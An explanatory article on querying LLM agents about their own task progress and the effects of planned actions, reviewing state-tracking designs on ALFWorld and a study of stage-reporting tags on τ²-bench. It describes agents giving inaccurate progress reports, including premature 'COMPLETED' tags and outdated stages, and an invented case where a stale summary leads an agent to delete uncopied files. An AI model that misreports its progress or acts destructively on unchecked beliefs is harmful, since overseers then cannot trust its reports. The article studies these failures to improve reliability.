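# Asking an LLM agent where it is in a task and what its actions would do

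## What is a self-query, and what would make its answer true?

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. An agent is such a model run in a loop where it reads results, chooses an action, and reads the new results. Examples include coding assistants that edit files and run tests, and programs that fill in web forms or update a database. Because an agent works in language, anyone can interrupt it and ask about its progress or its next action. A self-query is an explicit question about the agent's own situation, such as "Where was I?" or "What would happen if I deleted this folder?" It may come from the operator, the software around the model, or the agent itself.

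The model usually answers in fluent first-person prose, and it is easy to treat its answer like a colleague's. Whether that is wise depends on what information the model had and what one checks the answer against.

### The agent loop

Codex CLI, for example, is a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on a programmer's own machine. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it works step by step. The software first assembles a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools, some facts about the machine, and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that displays a file. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This can repeat for hundreds of tool calls. When the model replies with a message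 instead, the turn ends and the user takes over.

The model writes a command, and ordinary software, which engineers call the harness, executes it, so the model never touches a file directly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness.

The turn ends when a closing message arrives, such as Bolin's example, "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The loop as he describes it has no step that compares the message with what is on disk.

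### What the model has to go on

A model's context is the text it can read when it produces its next output. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, defines context as the set of tokens (the word fragments in which a model processes text) that go in when the model generates output.

Nothing else carries over from one step to the next. Van Duijn and colleagues write the model as a function,

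f(p) → a,

where p is the prompt and a the answer. The model's parameters stay the same between calls, and no variable inside it holds a history. If the next call is to take account of the last one, the earlier material has to be in the new prompt p′, and in an agent it is the harness that puts it there.

Commercial interfaces follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells programmers to send the full conversation with each request. A newer option, still in beta, lets the server hold the conversation for a few minutes between requests, but this only changes where the history is stored. Providers also cache computation. Bolin explains that a request can reuse work from an earlier one if both prompts begin with exactly the same text. This saves time and money but doesn't give the model a memory of its own, because without the cache the model would just repeat the same computation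 on that text.

The manual adds that earlier turns under the model's name may not have come from the model, since a developer can write "synthetic" assistant messages and send them along with the rest. An agent that consults its past is therefore reading a document, parts of which someone else may have written.

The context may also have been edited. A model can take in only so much text at once, and a long task eventually fills the space. The harness or the provider then uses compaction, which replaces older turns with something shorter. In the version that Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes, the model writes a summary, and programmers can write their own summarization prompt if the default summary drops something that a later turn needs. Anthropic's guide to context engineering also warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance only becomes apparent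 later. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes a replacement item that carries the needed context forward but that humans can't read. Calling the context "text" is therefore a slight simplification, though it does little harm in most of what follows.

An agent can also write notes to a file and read them after its context is cleared, but the notes can affect its answer only once the harness loads them back into the context.

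The model reads only the context, while the transcript is the harness's complete record of messages, tool calls and results. The two hold the same events on a short task but can differ after compaction.

### Questions about the present and questions about an action

A state query asks about the present or the past. Some are trivial. The Codex harness inserts a message that gives the current working directory, and appends a new one whenever the directory changes, so the agent can answer "Which directory am I in?" by copying a line. "How many files have I copied?" is harder, because the agent must count through a long history, rely on a summary, or call a tool that lists the folder before answering.

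A consequence query asks what a possible action would lead to. A little notation helps here. Let s be the environment state, meaning the facts about the files, database or website on which the agent works. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, note that when an agent acts on the outside world, the environment's transition function settles what the next state will be. Call that function T and the action a (no longer the answer, as above). Then

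s′ = T(s, a).

A state query is about the current state s or an earlier state. A consequence query is about T(s, a) for an action a that the agent has not taken.

The agent can't directly access s or T, only its context, c. The model uses c to compute its activations, the numbers inside it while it processes text, and uses those to compute the next output. A fact about the disk can therefore shape the answer only if it has left some trace in c or if training has equipped the model to guess it. Liu and van der Schaar describe the context as the agent's working memory, effectively a concatenation of all previous states and actions, but after compaction the context holds less than that.

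Who asks the question doesn't affect whether the answer is true. The operator may type it, the harness may insert it every ten steps, or the model may write it while working. In each case, the question enters the context and the model produces an output. People disagree about what to call this process. Liu and van der Schaar distinguish metacognition that is intrinsic to the agent from the extrinsic kind that a human-designed loop imposes. When a harness calls a model a second time to criticize its own output, much of the literature uses the term "self-reflection", but van Duijn and colleagues say it is debatable whether the model or the harness does the reflecting.

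### Monitoring and control

"Metacognition" is a term from psychology for keeping track of and steering one's own thinking. Koriat (2007), in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, gives the example of a student preparing for an exam. She reads, connects the material to what she already remembers, and tries to memorize it. As she does so, she also checks how the studying is going (monitoring) and adjusts it accordingly (control), perhaps by rereading a chapter she has not absorbed.

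Nelson and Narens (1990) give the standard formal account in *Metamemory*. They split cognition into an object-level, which does the work, and a meta-level, which contains a model of the object-level. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, and control is the flow back down. They compare this to a telephone handset, where you learn about the other end by listening, not by speaking. Control likewise yields no information by itself, so monitoring has to be a separate component, logically independent of control.

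They also sketch mechanisms with only half of the loop. One issues commands but gets no feedback. Another, which they call "spylike", has information about a system but no power over it, like a time traveller who may not affect history.

Monitoring and control need separate evidence. An agent might correctly report that some files have no backup, then delete them anyway. If another agent's harness blocks every delete command, the files are safe, but the agent may not know which of them needed protecting. Correct answers are therefore evidence of monitoring, but good behaviour can have causes unrelated to the answers. To establish control, one has to show that the action depends on the answer, for instance by changing the answer and seeing whether the action changes with it.

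The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the feedback-loop idea to a 1960 book by George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, whose basic unit has the steps test, operate, test, exit. The unit compares the current state with the goal, acts on any discrepancy, compares again, and stops when none remains. The agent loop is similar in outline, except that an agent can stop without comparing the current state with the goal.

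The psychological term does not fit perfectly. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) find no consensus on what the term means for language models, and note that authors often use it for simply reflecting on an output and revising it. Also, the judgments that Nelson and Narens study concern a person's own memory, whereas "How many files have I copied?" is about a disk. The structure of the loop carries over to agents more than its subject matter does.

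### Four things to check an answer against

In this invented example, an agent must copy 40 files to a new folder and then delete the originals. It issues copy commands for 25 of them, but two fail with an error, so 23 copies exist. Then the context fills up, and compaction replaces the older turns with a summary that includes the line "25 of 40 files copied" but not the error messages. When the harness sends the question "Where was I?", the agent answers that it has copied 25 files and has 15 to go.

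Checked against the environment state, the answer is false, because the disk holds 23 copies and 17 files still need copying.

The answer is faithful to the context, since the model reproduced the only figure it had. But it doesn't match the complete transcript, which still contains the two errors and would lead a careful reader to 23. Someone who grades agents on such questions has to decide which of the two texts to check answers against, and after compaction the choice can reverse the grade.

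We don't yet know whether the answer matches the model's activations. A natural guess is that they encode the number 25, because the model has just read it, but the answer alone does not establish this. Researchers investigate such questions with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given fact from the activations. If one of the error messages had remained in the context, the activations might even encode a discrepancy that does not appear in the answer.

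The standards are worth distinguishing because failing each one calls for a different fix. If an answer is faithful to the context but false about the disk, the fix is to correct the summary or instruct the agent to list the folder before it replies. If the context is correct and the answer departs from it, the agent has misread the context. If the activations encode something different from the answer, better summaries will not help.

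An answer of "23" would be true but not necessarily better. If the agent gave it without looking at the disk, it would be true by luck and unfaithful to the context. If the agent had listed the folder first, the listing would support the answer, although the earlier summary would still contain the 25.

The agent can also be asked a consequence query, such as "What would deleting the originals do at this moment?" If no other copies exist, 17 files would be lost (40 − 23), but an agent that reasons correctly from its summary would answer 15. The error is harmless at this point because either number is a reason not to delete. Suppose the agent then copies the remaining 15 files without trouble. Its summary now lists 40 of 40 files as copied, while the disk holds 38. Asked again, the agent answers that nothing would be lost, and if it acts on that answer, the same two-file error leads to the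 loss of two files.

A consequence query thus adds a fourth thing to check the answer against, which is what happens once the agent takes the action. The agent can know the current state s perfectly and still answer incorrectly because it is wrong about T. For example, it might have the correct count of 23 but wrongly assume that deleted files go to a recycle bin. The action also needs a precise description. If "the originals" means only the 25 files that the summary counts as copied, deleting them destroys 2 files, not 17.

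This standard is awkward to apply when the answer leads the agent not to act, because the predicted loss never occurs. An evaluator then has to run the action on a copy of the environment or work out the result from known rules.

### Why fluency is not evidence of self-observation

The model could arrive at the answer "25 copied, 15 to go" in several ways, and the words could be identical in each. It may have read the figure off its context. It may instead have produced what usually holds at such a point in such a task. Van Duijn and colleagues describe this pattern in board games, where models can give plausible-sounding answers that suit games from their training text rather than the position on the board. With file copying, such a guess can easily pass unnoticed, because "I have copied some of the files and was about to continue" is a fairly safe thing to say halfway through. The answer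 may also draw on some internal state that tracks progress.

The quality of the prose doesn't help to tell them apart either, because language models produce fluent text whether or not there is anything to report. That fluency can give the reader an illusion that the answer is correct. People can have a related illusion about their own thinking when they reason in a hurry, because an answer that comes easily can seem correct, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

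Suppose a developer gives a model a history of synthetic messages, in which another program wrote every assistant turn, and then asks the model what it has done. If the model replies "I copied 25 files", it has read the history correctly, but it had no past of its own to observe.

Changing the inputs can separate the possibilities. If the summary is changed to "31 of 40", everything else stays the same, and the agent now answers 31, the answer came from the context. It is much harder to show that an answer came from an internal state. Researchers who use the word "introspection" strictly require a report to be accurate because it depends on the state it describes, without going through the model's visible text.

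Nelson and Narens faced a version of this problem with human subjects, and they stopped assuming that introspective reports show the mind accurately. They compare introspection to a telescope. An early astronomer might assume that the telescope gives a perfectly valid view, while a specialist in optics studies the telescope itself to find out where it is accurate and where it distorts. They add that even a distorted report deserves study, because a system may use its own reports as input and change its behaviour accordingly. In the invented example, the agent's answer of 25 goes into its context. At the next step the agent may carry on from file 26, leaving the two files that failed to copy uncopied.

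## How can an agent be given a command to ask about its own state?

Engineers build the question "Where was I?" into an agent so that an operator doesn't have to type it repeatedly during a long task. The model can restate its situation before every action, or it can have a query command that ordinary software answers. A second model can also keep a written description of the situation for the acting model to read, or a short statement of progress can replace the full history.

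Researchers have tried all of these on ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated home. The agent receives a task, such as putting a clean mug in the coffee machine. It types commands like "go to fridge 1", and the game replies in short stock sentences. The agent can't tell what a drawer holds until it goes there and looks, so it has to keep track of where it has searched. The success rates below aren't comparable across papers, because the models and step limits differ.

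### Restating the goal and the state at every step

Rozanov and Rei (2024) observed that agents lose sight of their instructions as an interaction gets longer. *StateAct* builds on ReAct, an earlier pattern in which the model writes a free-form thought before its action. At every step, the model writes the goal, its current state, a thought and an action, all in one output. The harness extracts the action and sends it to the game.

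The prompt contains one or more worked examples in this format instead of an explicit question, and the model continues the pattern. For instance, when the game reports a tomato on countertop 2, the model writes that its goal is to put a clean tomato in the fridge, that it is at countertop 2, that it is carrying nothing, and that it has already visited table 1 and countertop 1. It then writes the thought that it should take the tomato, followed by the command to take it.

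With gpt-3.5, an old OpenAI model, success on the 134 test tasks rose from 64% under ReAct to 77%. The extra lines lengthened the worked examples in the prompt from 590–935 tokens to 807–1,458. But the average run shrank from 31.5 steps to 19.1, so a full pass over the test tasks cost about $8 with either method.

It is less clear that the state line caused the improvement. Rozanov and Rei also removed parts of the format and averaged the results over five open models. They used ALFWorld, WebShop (a simulated online shop) and TextCraft (a crafting game modelled on Minecraft).

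| What the model writes before the action | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought (ReAct) | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Goal and thought | 65% | 18% | 30% |
| State and thought | 58% | 18% | 34% |
| Goal, state and thought (StateAct) | 66% | 28% | 31% |
| State only | 51% | 31% | 22% |

On ALFWorld, nearly all of the improvement comes from repeating the goal. Adding only the state line to ReAct doesn't improve the score, and adding it on top of the goal improves the score by one point. Rozanov and Rei suggest that state-tracking may not be the hard part of this game. On TextCraft, the state line helps more than the goal line, and on WebShop, the model does best when it writes the state and skips the thought.

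These averages also hide opposite effects on individual models. With the state line added to the thought, one Mistral model fell from 44% to 21% on ALFWorld, while a small Qwen model rose from 10% to 44%. Each figure comes from a single run, so gaps of a few points mean little. The paper also gives two ALFWorld results for StateAct on the Gemma model, 68% and 76%.

Some of this may depend more on format than on knowledge of the state. When Rozanov and Rei put the same fields into JSON, a common data format, StateAct's success rate with gpt-3.5 dropped from 77% to 58.5%. The same change lowered ReAct's by less than one percentage point.

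They also checked whether the state lines were correct, using a small program they wrote to follow the agent's actions. For example, if the agent types "go to fridge 1" and the game accepts the command, the program sets the location to fridge 1. The model's state lines agreed with the program 88% of the time.

### A query command that software answers

A simple program that can track the state well enough to grade the model could also supply the state to the model. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, built an agent along these lines. A program runs beside the game, reads the game's replies and keeps a record. The agent consults this record by typing a query instead of an action, and it receives the answer as its next observation.

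In ALFWorld the agent has four queries:

| Query | Answer | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| query where is (object) | The likeliest places, with probabilities | Probabilities, or the record if the agent has already seen that particular object |
| query what is in (place) | The objects seen there, or a note that the agent hasn't searched it | Record |
| query searched (place) | Whether the agent has looked there | Record |
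| query state | The agent's location, what it is holding, the objects it has seen and the places it has searched | Record |

Deterministic rules turn each reply from the game into entries in the record, such as "cabinet 1: searched" or "holding: egg 1". The answer to "query state" is read directly from these entries, without using a language model.

Probabilities come in only for objects that the agent hasn't found. Suppose the game's rules allow an egg to start in any of n places. Before the search, each place r gets the probability

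b(r) = 1/n.

If the agent searches a place r* and finds no egg, the program sets b(r*) to zero and rescales the rest so that they again add up to 1:

new b(r) = b(r) / (1 − b(r*)).

Once the agent sees the egg, that place gets probability 1.

Kumar and colleagues show how this works on a task that requires heating an egg and putting it in the garbage can. The agent begins with "query where is egg" and gets back seven places, each with a probability of 0.14. It searches the fridge, three countertops and the microwave but doesn't find the egg. It then repeats the query and gets back only the garbage can and the sink, at 0.50 each. The egg is already in the garbage can. The agent finishes in 20 steps with two queries. The same model without the query command uses all 30 of its steps searching cabinets, drawers and other places, and never looks in the garbage can.

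Queries don't count toward the 30 steps because the game never receives them. The program answers them from its own record, so nothing in the simulated home changes. The prompt tells the agent that queries are free, but this is true only of the step budget. The model still has to generate each query, and both the question and the answer take up room in the context. Kumar and colleagues don't report token counts, but they end a run if the agent makes ten queries in a row.

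They tested three models on ALFWorld and two other text games, and combined the queries with a checker that rejects impossible actions before they reach the game. The combination helped in every case. They report the results as curves of reward against steps used, not as single figures, and queries don't count as steps there either. The benefit for Sonnet 4.6, by far the strongest model to which any of these papers applies its design, was small on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld (a game of school science experiments) because the model already solved most of the tasks. It was substantial on BabyAI, a grid world in which the agent sees only what is in its field of view.

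Half of the test agents already wrote a one-sentence reflection on their state before each action, in a format called ReflAct. The combination improved those agents too, which suggests that an outside record helps even when an agent already restates its state in its own words.

The program also contains the game's placement rules, which the agent could not have learned by keeping better track of its own state. These rules let the program rule out cabinets and drawers for eggs before the search begins. To separate the effect of the rules from that of memory, Kumar and colleagues tested a memory-only version with Llama and Qwen models. It still answers questions about what the agent has seen, but for an unseen object it reports only that the agent hasn't seen it yet. This version helped in some settings, but the full version was consistently better. Part of the gain therefore comes from extra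 knowledge about the game, and the evidence that agents benefit from querying their own record alone is weaker than the main result.

The probabilities also helped the agents finish tasks faster. In a modified ALFWorld, where some hiding places were much more likely than others, one version of the program listed the possible places in random order without their probabilities. Agents using this version eventually solved about as many tasks but took longer.

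A program's answers can also be wrong or incomplete. In a ScienceWorld run, the seeds were in the bathroom according to the task description, but the program spread the probability evenly over six rooms. The agent went to the bathroom anyway because the instruction was still in its context. The checker made a more harmful mistake in the egg run, where it blocked an attempt to heat the egg and advised putting the egg in the microwave first. The agent followed the advice, and heating failed twice. Heating worked only after the agent took the egg out again, which meant that following the advice used up six of the 20 steps.

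### A belief state that a second model writes

Kumar and colleagues wrote their rules separately for each game, and they don't present this as a practical solution for open-ended settings. Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-BRACE*, give the record-keeping to a language model instead. They split the agent into a belief model, which writes down what is known about the situation, and a policy model, which chooses the action. Both start from the same small model, with 3 or 4 billion parameters. At each step,

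b′ = f(G, b, o)

a = π(G, b′, o)

where G is the goal, b the previous belief text, o the newest observation, f the belief model and π the policy model. Neither model reads the full history. The last action isn't among the inputs to f either, so the belief model has to infer what the agent just did from the game's reply.

The belief text is a list of short claims, each with one of seven certainty labels from "confirmed" down to "unknown". "Confirmed" means the agent observed the fact on this turn. "Almost certain" means it observed the fact earlier and has seen nothing to contradict it since. "Possible" suits a place that the agent hasn't visited but has some reason to suspect. The list must cover the agent's location, known exits, objects that matter for the goal, what the agent is carrying, and progress toward each sub-goal.

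The prompt also sets out how to update the list. If the new observation confirms a claim, the belief model changes the claim's label to "confirmed". If the observation contradicts a claim, the model has to replace the claim immediately. In one of the paper's examples, the agent opens a plain door and the entry for the south exit changes from "possible" to "confirmed", while the location of a cookbook it hasn't found stays "unknown".

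The belief text may not contain plans, including intended actions, recommendations and phrases such as "I should". Singh and colleagues want the belief model to describe the world and leave decisions to the policy model. The ban may also prevent errors, because a later update could easily turn "the agent will put the key in the chest" into "the key is in the chest".

The two models train together by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outputs. The policy model earns a reward for completing the task. The belief model's reward has several parts, and two of them correspond to standards of truth from the previous section. One compares the text with what the agent has just read:

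reward = (new facts added / all new facts) × (1 − stale claims / all claims).

If an observation contains four new facts, the belief model adds three of them, and one of its ten claims is out of date, the reward is 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. The other part compares each claim and its label with the true state of the game. A separate language model does the grading for both parts.

Singh and colleagues trained the agent on text-adventure quests and tested it on quests, treasure hunts and cooking games. On average, it succeeded in 72.8% of games with the 3-billion-parameter model and 79.3% with the 4-billion one. The same models averaged 58.3% and 74.0% when they were trained only for success and read the full history. On cooking games, however, the larger model did better with the full history (75.5%) than with the belief text (69.0%).

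The main benefit is that the context length stays nearly constant, whereas a full history grows with every step. However, the harness has to run two models at each step, and the agent tends to take more steps. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the average number of steps rose from 29.8 to 35.0. On ALFWorld, it roughly doubled, from 19.1 to 39.1, while the success rate rose from 27.9% to 30.7%.

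A written belief can also hurt performance. When the belief model stayed fixed and only the policy model was trained, success with the larger model fell to 56.7%, below the 65.3% of the untrained model playing without a written belief. Success fell to 45.3% with a plain summary in place of labelled claims. A mediocre description of the situation can evidently be worse than none if the acting model can't see the history.

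According to the grading model, at least 95% of "confirmed" claims were true, but so were 68% of the claims marked "unknown" early on. Singh and colleagues also compute a Brier score, the average squared gap between a claim's stated probability and the truth (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 would score 0.25. The belief model's score improved from 0.40 to 0.28 over an episode. That is still worse than chance, although they describe it as well below the chance level of 0.25. One reason for the poor score may be that converting the labels to numbers gives "unknown" a probability of zero, even though calling a cookbook's location unknown doesn't rule out any particular place.

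### A progress statement in place of the history

A few months earlier, *PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used a forward-looking description, a line that names the current stage of the agent's task. If the goal is to clean a knife and put it on the dining table, the line first reads "find the knife". For a task with two books, it can include a count, as in "find the book (2 of 2)".

With only such a line, an agent would know that it should find the knife but could open the same drawer again and again. The harness therefore keeps a list of the actions the agent has tried during the current stage. The context also includes the goal, the latest observation, the actions now available and a few older observations the agent chose to save.

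All of this takes one model call per step. The model decides whether to save the last observation, writes the progress line, and then chooses an action. If the progress line is the same as before, the harness adds the action to the list of attempts.

Jiang and colleagues trained the model on successful runs divided into stages by another language model, with some help from simple rules and human annotators. Across eight environments, the model completed 81.0% of tasks, while the best earlier system trained on the same benchmark completed 65.4%. They report this 15.6-percentage-point difference as a relative improvement of 23.9%. The model averaged 9.5 steps, compared with 13.0 for a different earlier system.

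It is hard to know how much of this is due to the progress line. Jiang and colleagues describe the training runs in their abstract as identical to those of the earlier systems, but they explain in the appendix that they generated new runs for ScienceWorld from the game's own model solutions. ScienceWorld is also where success rose most, from 42.0% to 85.5%. The earlier system did better on two environments that involve looking up facts about weather and films.

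A more controlled comparison on ALFWorld, with a 1-billion-parameter model, separates the effect of the training data from the effect of what the agent reads. An agent that read the full history and imitated every action in the successful runs completed 48.5% of tasks. Training it to skip the unproductive actions, while it still read the full history, raised this by 36 points to 84.5%. Replacing the history with a progress line added another 5.5 points, bringing it to 90.0%.

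The drop in token use is easier to credit to the design. Over the whole evaluation, the model read about 502,000 tokens, down from 1,016,000. It wrote about 26,000, up from 15,000, because it had to produce a progress line and a decision about saving at every step. The number of steps barely changed.

A progress line also depends on the task advancing through recognizable stages. When Singh and colleagues retrained PABU on their quests with the 4-billion-parameter model, it solved 82.2% of the quests but only 32.5% of the cooking games, which were new to it. They attribute the lower score to cooking's sub-goals, which don't follow a steady line of progress. The exact figures deserve some caution because they come from a rival group's version of the method.

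### Who answers, and when

The four designs divide the work differently:

| Design | Who answers | When | What the acting model reads next |
|---|---|---|---|
| StateAct | The acting model | Every step | The history, with all earlier state lines |
| Belief queries | A program | When the agent asks | The history, with all earlier answers |
| Agent-BRACE | A second model | Every step | The current belief text and the newest observation |
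| PABU | The acting model, while the harness lists its attempts | Every step | The progress line, attempts, available actions, saved observations and the newest observation |

A program always gives the same answer for the same record, and it doesn't lose count after a hundred steps. But someone has to write its rules, which is feasible in ALFWorld because the game's replies follow fixed patterns. A language model can keep notes on less regular text, but it may misread it.

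Coding agents often have a better option than either, because a command that lists a folder is also a state query, and its answer comes from the environment. The program beside ALFWorld can't get answers that way, since its record contains only what the agent has already seen and guesses about the rest.

An agent can also ask itself about its own state. Some harnesses offer a "thinking tool", which the model calls to write down its reflections and which returns no new information. These reflections resemble StateAct's state line, except that the model decides when to write them.

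An agent that queries its state only when needed uses fewer tokens than one that queries at every step, but it has to recognize when it needs a query. To help with this, Kumar and colleagues tell the agent to query whenever it feels stuck, for example if the game repeatedly returns a message that nothing happened. They also include a worked example of the command in use. A harness could enforce the same rule by inserting a state query after every failed action.

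Another natural time to use the command is just after compaction, when a summary has replaced the older turns. None of the four papers tests this. Agent-BRACE and PABU avoid the situation by never accumulating a long history.

The designs also differ in whether the answer has to influence the action. A StateAct agent can write a correct state line and then ignore it, because everything it needs is elsewhere in the context. In Agent-BRACE, the policy model gets information from before the latest observation only through the belief text. Success drops sharply when the belief model is untrained, which is consistent with the actions depending on that text.

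### What happens to a wrong answer

In the designs above, the answer stays in the agent's context, where the model reads it later. Researchers who only want to measure the agent can instead ask the question in a copy of the context and discard the answer.

In StateAct, a mistaken state line appears alongside the observations that contradict it, so the model may notice the conflict. The answer to a belief query can also become outdated. In the egg task, the list of seven places was still in the context after the agent had searched five of them. Repeating the query produced a current list, because the program had since updated its record.

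Errors are harder to correct when the description replaces the history. Suppose the belief model in Agent-BRACE writes that a drawer is empty, even though the game has just reported a key in it. The report is gone by the next step. The model must replace a claim that a new observation contradicts, but the agent will get such an observation only if it opens the drawer again, and it has little reason to open a drawer it believes is empty. PABU has a similar weakness if the model fails to save an observation that it needs later.

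The same problem affects progress files, which let an agent resume work after its context is cleared or a new session begins. While it works, the agent writes to a file what it has finished and what remains. At the start of the next session, the harness loads the file into the context or instructs the agent to read it first. The earlier session thus records where the agent is in the task while it still has the details, but it can't correct the record afterwards, and the new session may have nothing else to go on.

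In the file-copying example from the previous section, a progress file with the wrong count would pass the error on to the next session. If the file also records how to check the progress, for instance by comparing the two folders, the next session can work from a current count even if the old one was wrong.

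## Can an agent say where it is in a task?

The software around an agent usually has to determine whether the work has started, is under way or is finished, because that decides whether the loop should continue. It rarely needs an exact count of copied files. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examined 17 agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build harnesses. In 13 of them, the decision to continue or stop depends on something the model generates, such as an agreed closing phrase or a reply without a tool call. The frameworks were hand-picked, so the count doesn't show how common the practice is overall.

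They then tested whether models can correctly name the current stage throughout a task. Almost every model was reliable at some stages and unreliable at others, and the weak stage differed between models.

Most of Wang and colleagues' evidence comes from a standing instruction to report, which the model has to remember and carry out while it works on something else. A direct question at a chosen moment is different because it is the last thing in the context and the model only has to answer it. They also ran a small test with direct questions and got quite different results.

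### Four tags for a customer-service agent

τ²-bench is a public benchmark in which an agent with tools helps a simulated customer, for example one with a slow phone connection. Wang and colleagues left the tasks and tools alone and added one instruction. The agent had to end every message to the customer with one of four tags:

| Tag | When it applies |
|---|---|
| NEEDS_INFO | The agent is still gathering information |
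| READY | The agent is about to act, and nothing has changed yet |
| POST_OBS | Something has changed, but the task isn't done |
| COMPLETED | Nothing remains to be done |

To find the correct tag, a program replays the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment and reads the resulting state. If the benchmark's success tests pass, the task is complete. Twenty of the tasks also require the agent to transfer the customer to a human, and those count as complete only after the transfer. The program determines the correct tag from the environment state before it reads the agent's tag, so the agent's wording can't influence which tag is counted as correct.

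The environment state can't show whether the agent has all the information it needs, so the program accepts either NEEDS_INFO or READY before the first change. This makes the opening stage easy. A model that wrote READY on every message would score 100% in that stage and 0% afterwards.

### Wrong in the middle or late at the end

Eleven models ran all 114 of the telecom tasks. Four of them mostly ignored the instruction and tagged about 10% of their messages at best, while the other seven tagged at least 93%. Five of those seven show how much the pattern varies:

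| Model | Correct before acting | Correct mid-task | Correct after completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (JSON wrapper removed) | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra (JSON wrapper removed) | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |

GPT-6 Astra wrapped every reply in JSON, which the original scoring program rejected, so it first scored 0% at every stage. A harness with an equally strict parser would have received no usable reports from it. Read without the wrapper, its tags correctly named the middle stage every time. The model ran at the lowest reasoning setting and wrote out reasoning before only 1% of its replies.

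The older models got worse as the middle stage went on. GPT-5.5 was right 21.7% of the time in the first fifth of that stage and 7.3% in the last fifth. For the five models that did worst mid-task, 82–90% of the wrong but well-formed tags were for a stage that had already ended. The rest were COMPLETED tags given too early.

The errors also came in clusters. In 67% of GPT-5.5's conversations with at least two mid-task tags, every one of those tags was wrong. Most of these conversations involved phones with several faults, so some of the errors may reflect how the agent interpreted READY. An agent that has fixed one fault and is turning to the next is ready to act in the ordinary sense, even though the instruction reserves READY for the time before anything has changed. We can't tell from the scores whether the agent interpreted the tag this way or failed to notice the change. Wang and colleagues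 likewise say that the outdated tags don't establish that the model's internal tracking is delayed.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 have the opposite problem. Opus 5 was right 94.7% of the time mid-task but only 63.6% after completion (on 106 of the 114 tasks). Every wrong tag that Astra, Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash gave after completion was for an earlier stage.

These models may apply a stricter standard for what counts as finished. Astra never wrote COMPLETED at the 18 checkpoints that followed a transfer to a human, or at 42 others where the fault was gone but the customer hadn't yet confirmed this. All 65 of its correct completion tags came from the remaining 75 checkpoints. This evidence is rough, because a program identified the customer's confirmation by keywords such as "fixed" and "thanks". Wang and colleagues also don't claim that caution caused the errors. A harness that relied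 on Astra's tags would stop late on some tasks, and perhaps not at all after a transfer, but it would hardly ever cut off unfinished work.

A wrong tag doesn't mean the task is going badly, either. GPT-5.5 solved one task even though both of its mid-task tags were READY.

### Four ways to get a report wrong

In a natural conversation, the experimenter can't choose when a report is due, so Wang and colleagues built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted scenarios, half about scheduling and half about customer support. In one, the user wants to move a meeting to Friday and notify the participants. The script supplies the whole history up to a checkpoint, including the assistant's earlier turns, and the model writes only the next turn. Each model therefore faces the same situation, and its earlier mistakes can't carry over.

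Each scenario has five checkpoints. The assistant should add a tag when it still needs information, when it is waiting for the user to confirm, when it has finished the first of two steps, and when it has finished both. At the remaining checkpoint, the user has just confirmed, and the assistant should call a tool without adding a tag.

After the meeting has moved, the assistant should tell the user that it will notify the participants next, and add the tag for unfinished work. It can fail in four ways. It might call the notification tool immediately instead of reporting, report correctly but leave out the tag, format the tag incorrectly, or add a well-formed tag for the wrong stage. An evaluation that checks only the final state of the calendar could miss all four failures.

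Of the seven models that completed the main experiment, six gave a correct report at most 19% of the time while waiting for confirmation and at most 16% after the first step. The seventh, GPT-5.5, was right 34.5% of the time after the first step and had higher, similar scores at three other checkpoints. When the task was finished, all seven were right 54% to 98% of the time. Claude Opus 5, which Wang and colleagues tested later, was right 98.8% of the time at the end, so its tendency not to write COMPLETED on τ²-bench didn't carry over to StageIF.

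A follow-up experiment with the seven original models shows what happened at the two difficult checkpoints. In one version, the harness added a reminder about the tag just before the model answered:

| What the model did | Without a reminder | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Called a tool instead of reporting | 48.1% | 49.7% |
| Left out the tag | 25.4% | 16.6% |
| Wrote a malformed tag | 10.7% | 14.4% |
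| Named the wrong stage | about 4% | about 5% |
| Reported correctly | 11.4% | 14.0% |

Naming the wrong stage was the main error on τ²-bench among the models that did badly mid-task, but here it is the rarest.

The high scores at the end also warrant caution, because models seem to add tags freely once the work is over. When the user just said thanks after the final report, no further tag was due, but six of nine models added one every time, and the other three did so in at least 63% of cases.

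### What a missing tag shows

Most of the failures in StageIF are missing reports, and a model that skips a report might still have been able to give the right one. The failures are therefore weak evidence that models lose track of a task in the middle and find their place again at the end. An assistant that moves the meeting and then calls the notification tool without reporting in between has broken the reporting rule but picked the right next step. Text replies without a tag were usually useful too. In a related experiment, 91–100% of them passed a rough keyword check of whether they did what the task required.

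Wang and colleagues also changed how much the model needed to know. In one version, the context stated the true stage, so the model only had to copy it. This barely reduced the gap between the earlier checkpoints and the last one. For the six models with a clear gap, the upper confidence limit on the reduction was at most a sixth of the gap. In another version, the tag was constant, so the model could report it correctly without knowing the stage. The models still failed, somewhat more often than before. Not knowing the stage therefore can't explain most of the missing reports.

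Part of the problem is unrelated to reports. Two of nine models replied to the user at only about half of the earlier checkpoints, even when the prompt didn't mention tags, because they called a tool instead. The reporting instruction made these two models even less likely to reply but made no clear difference for six others.

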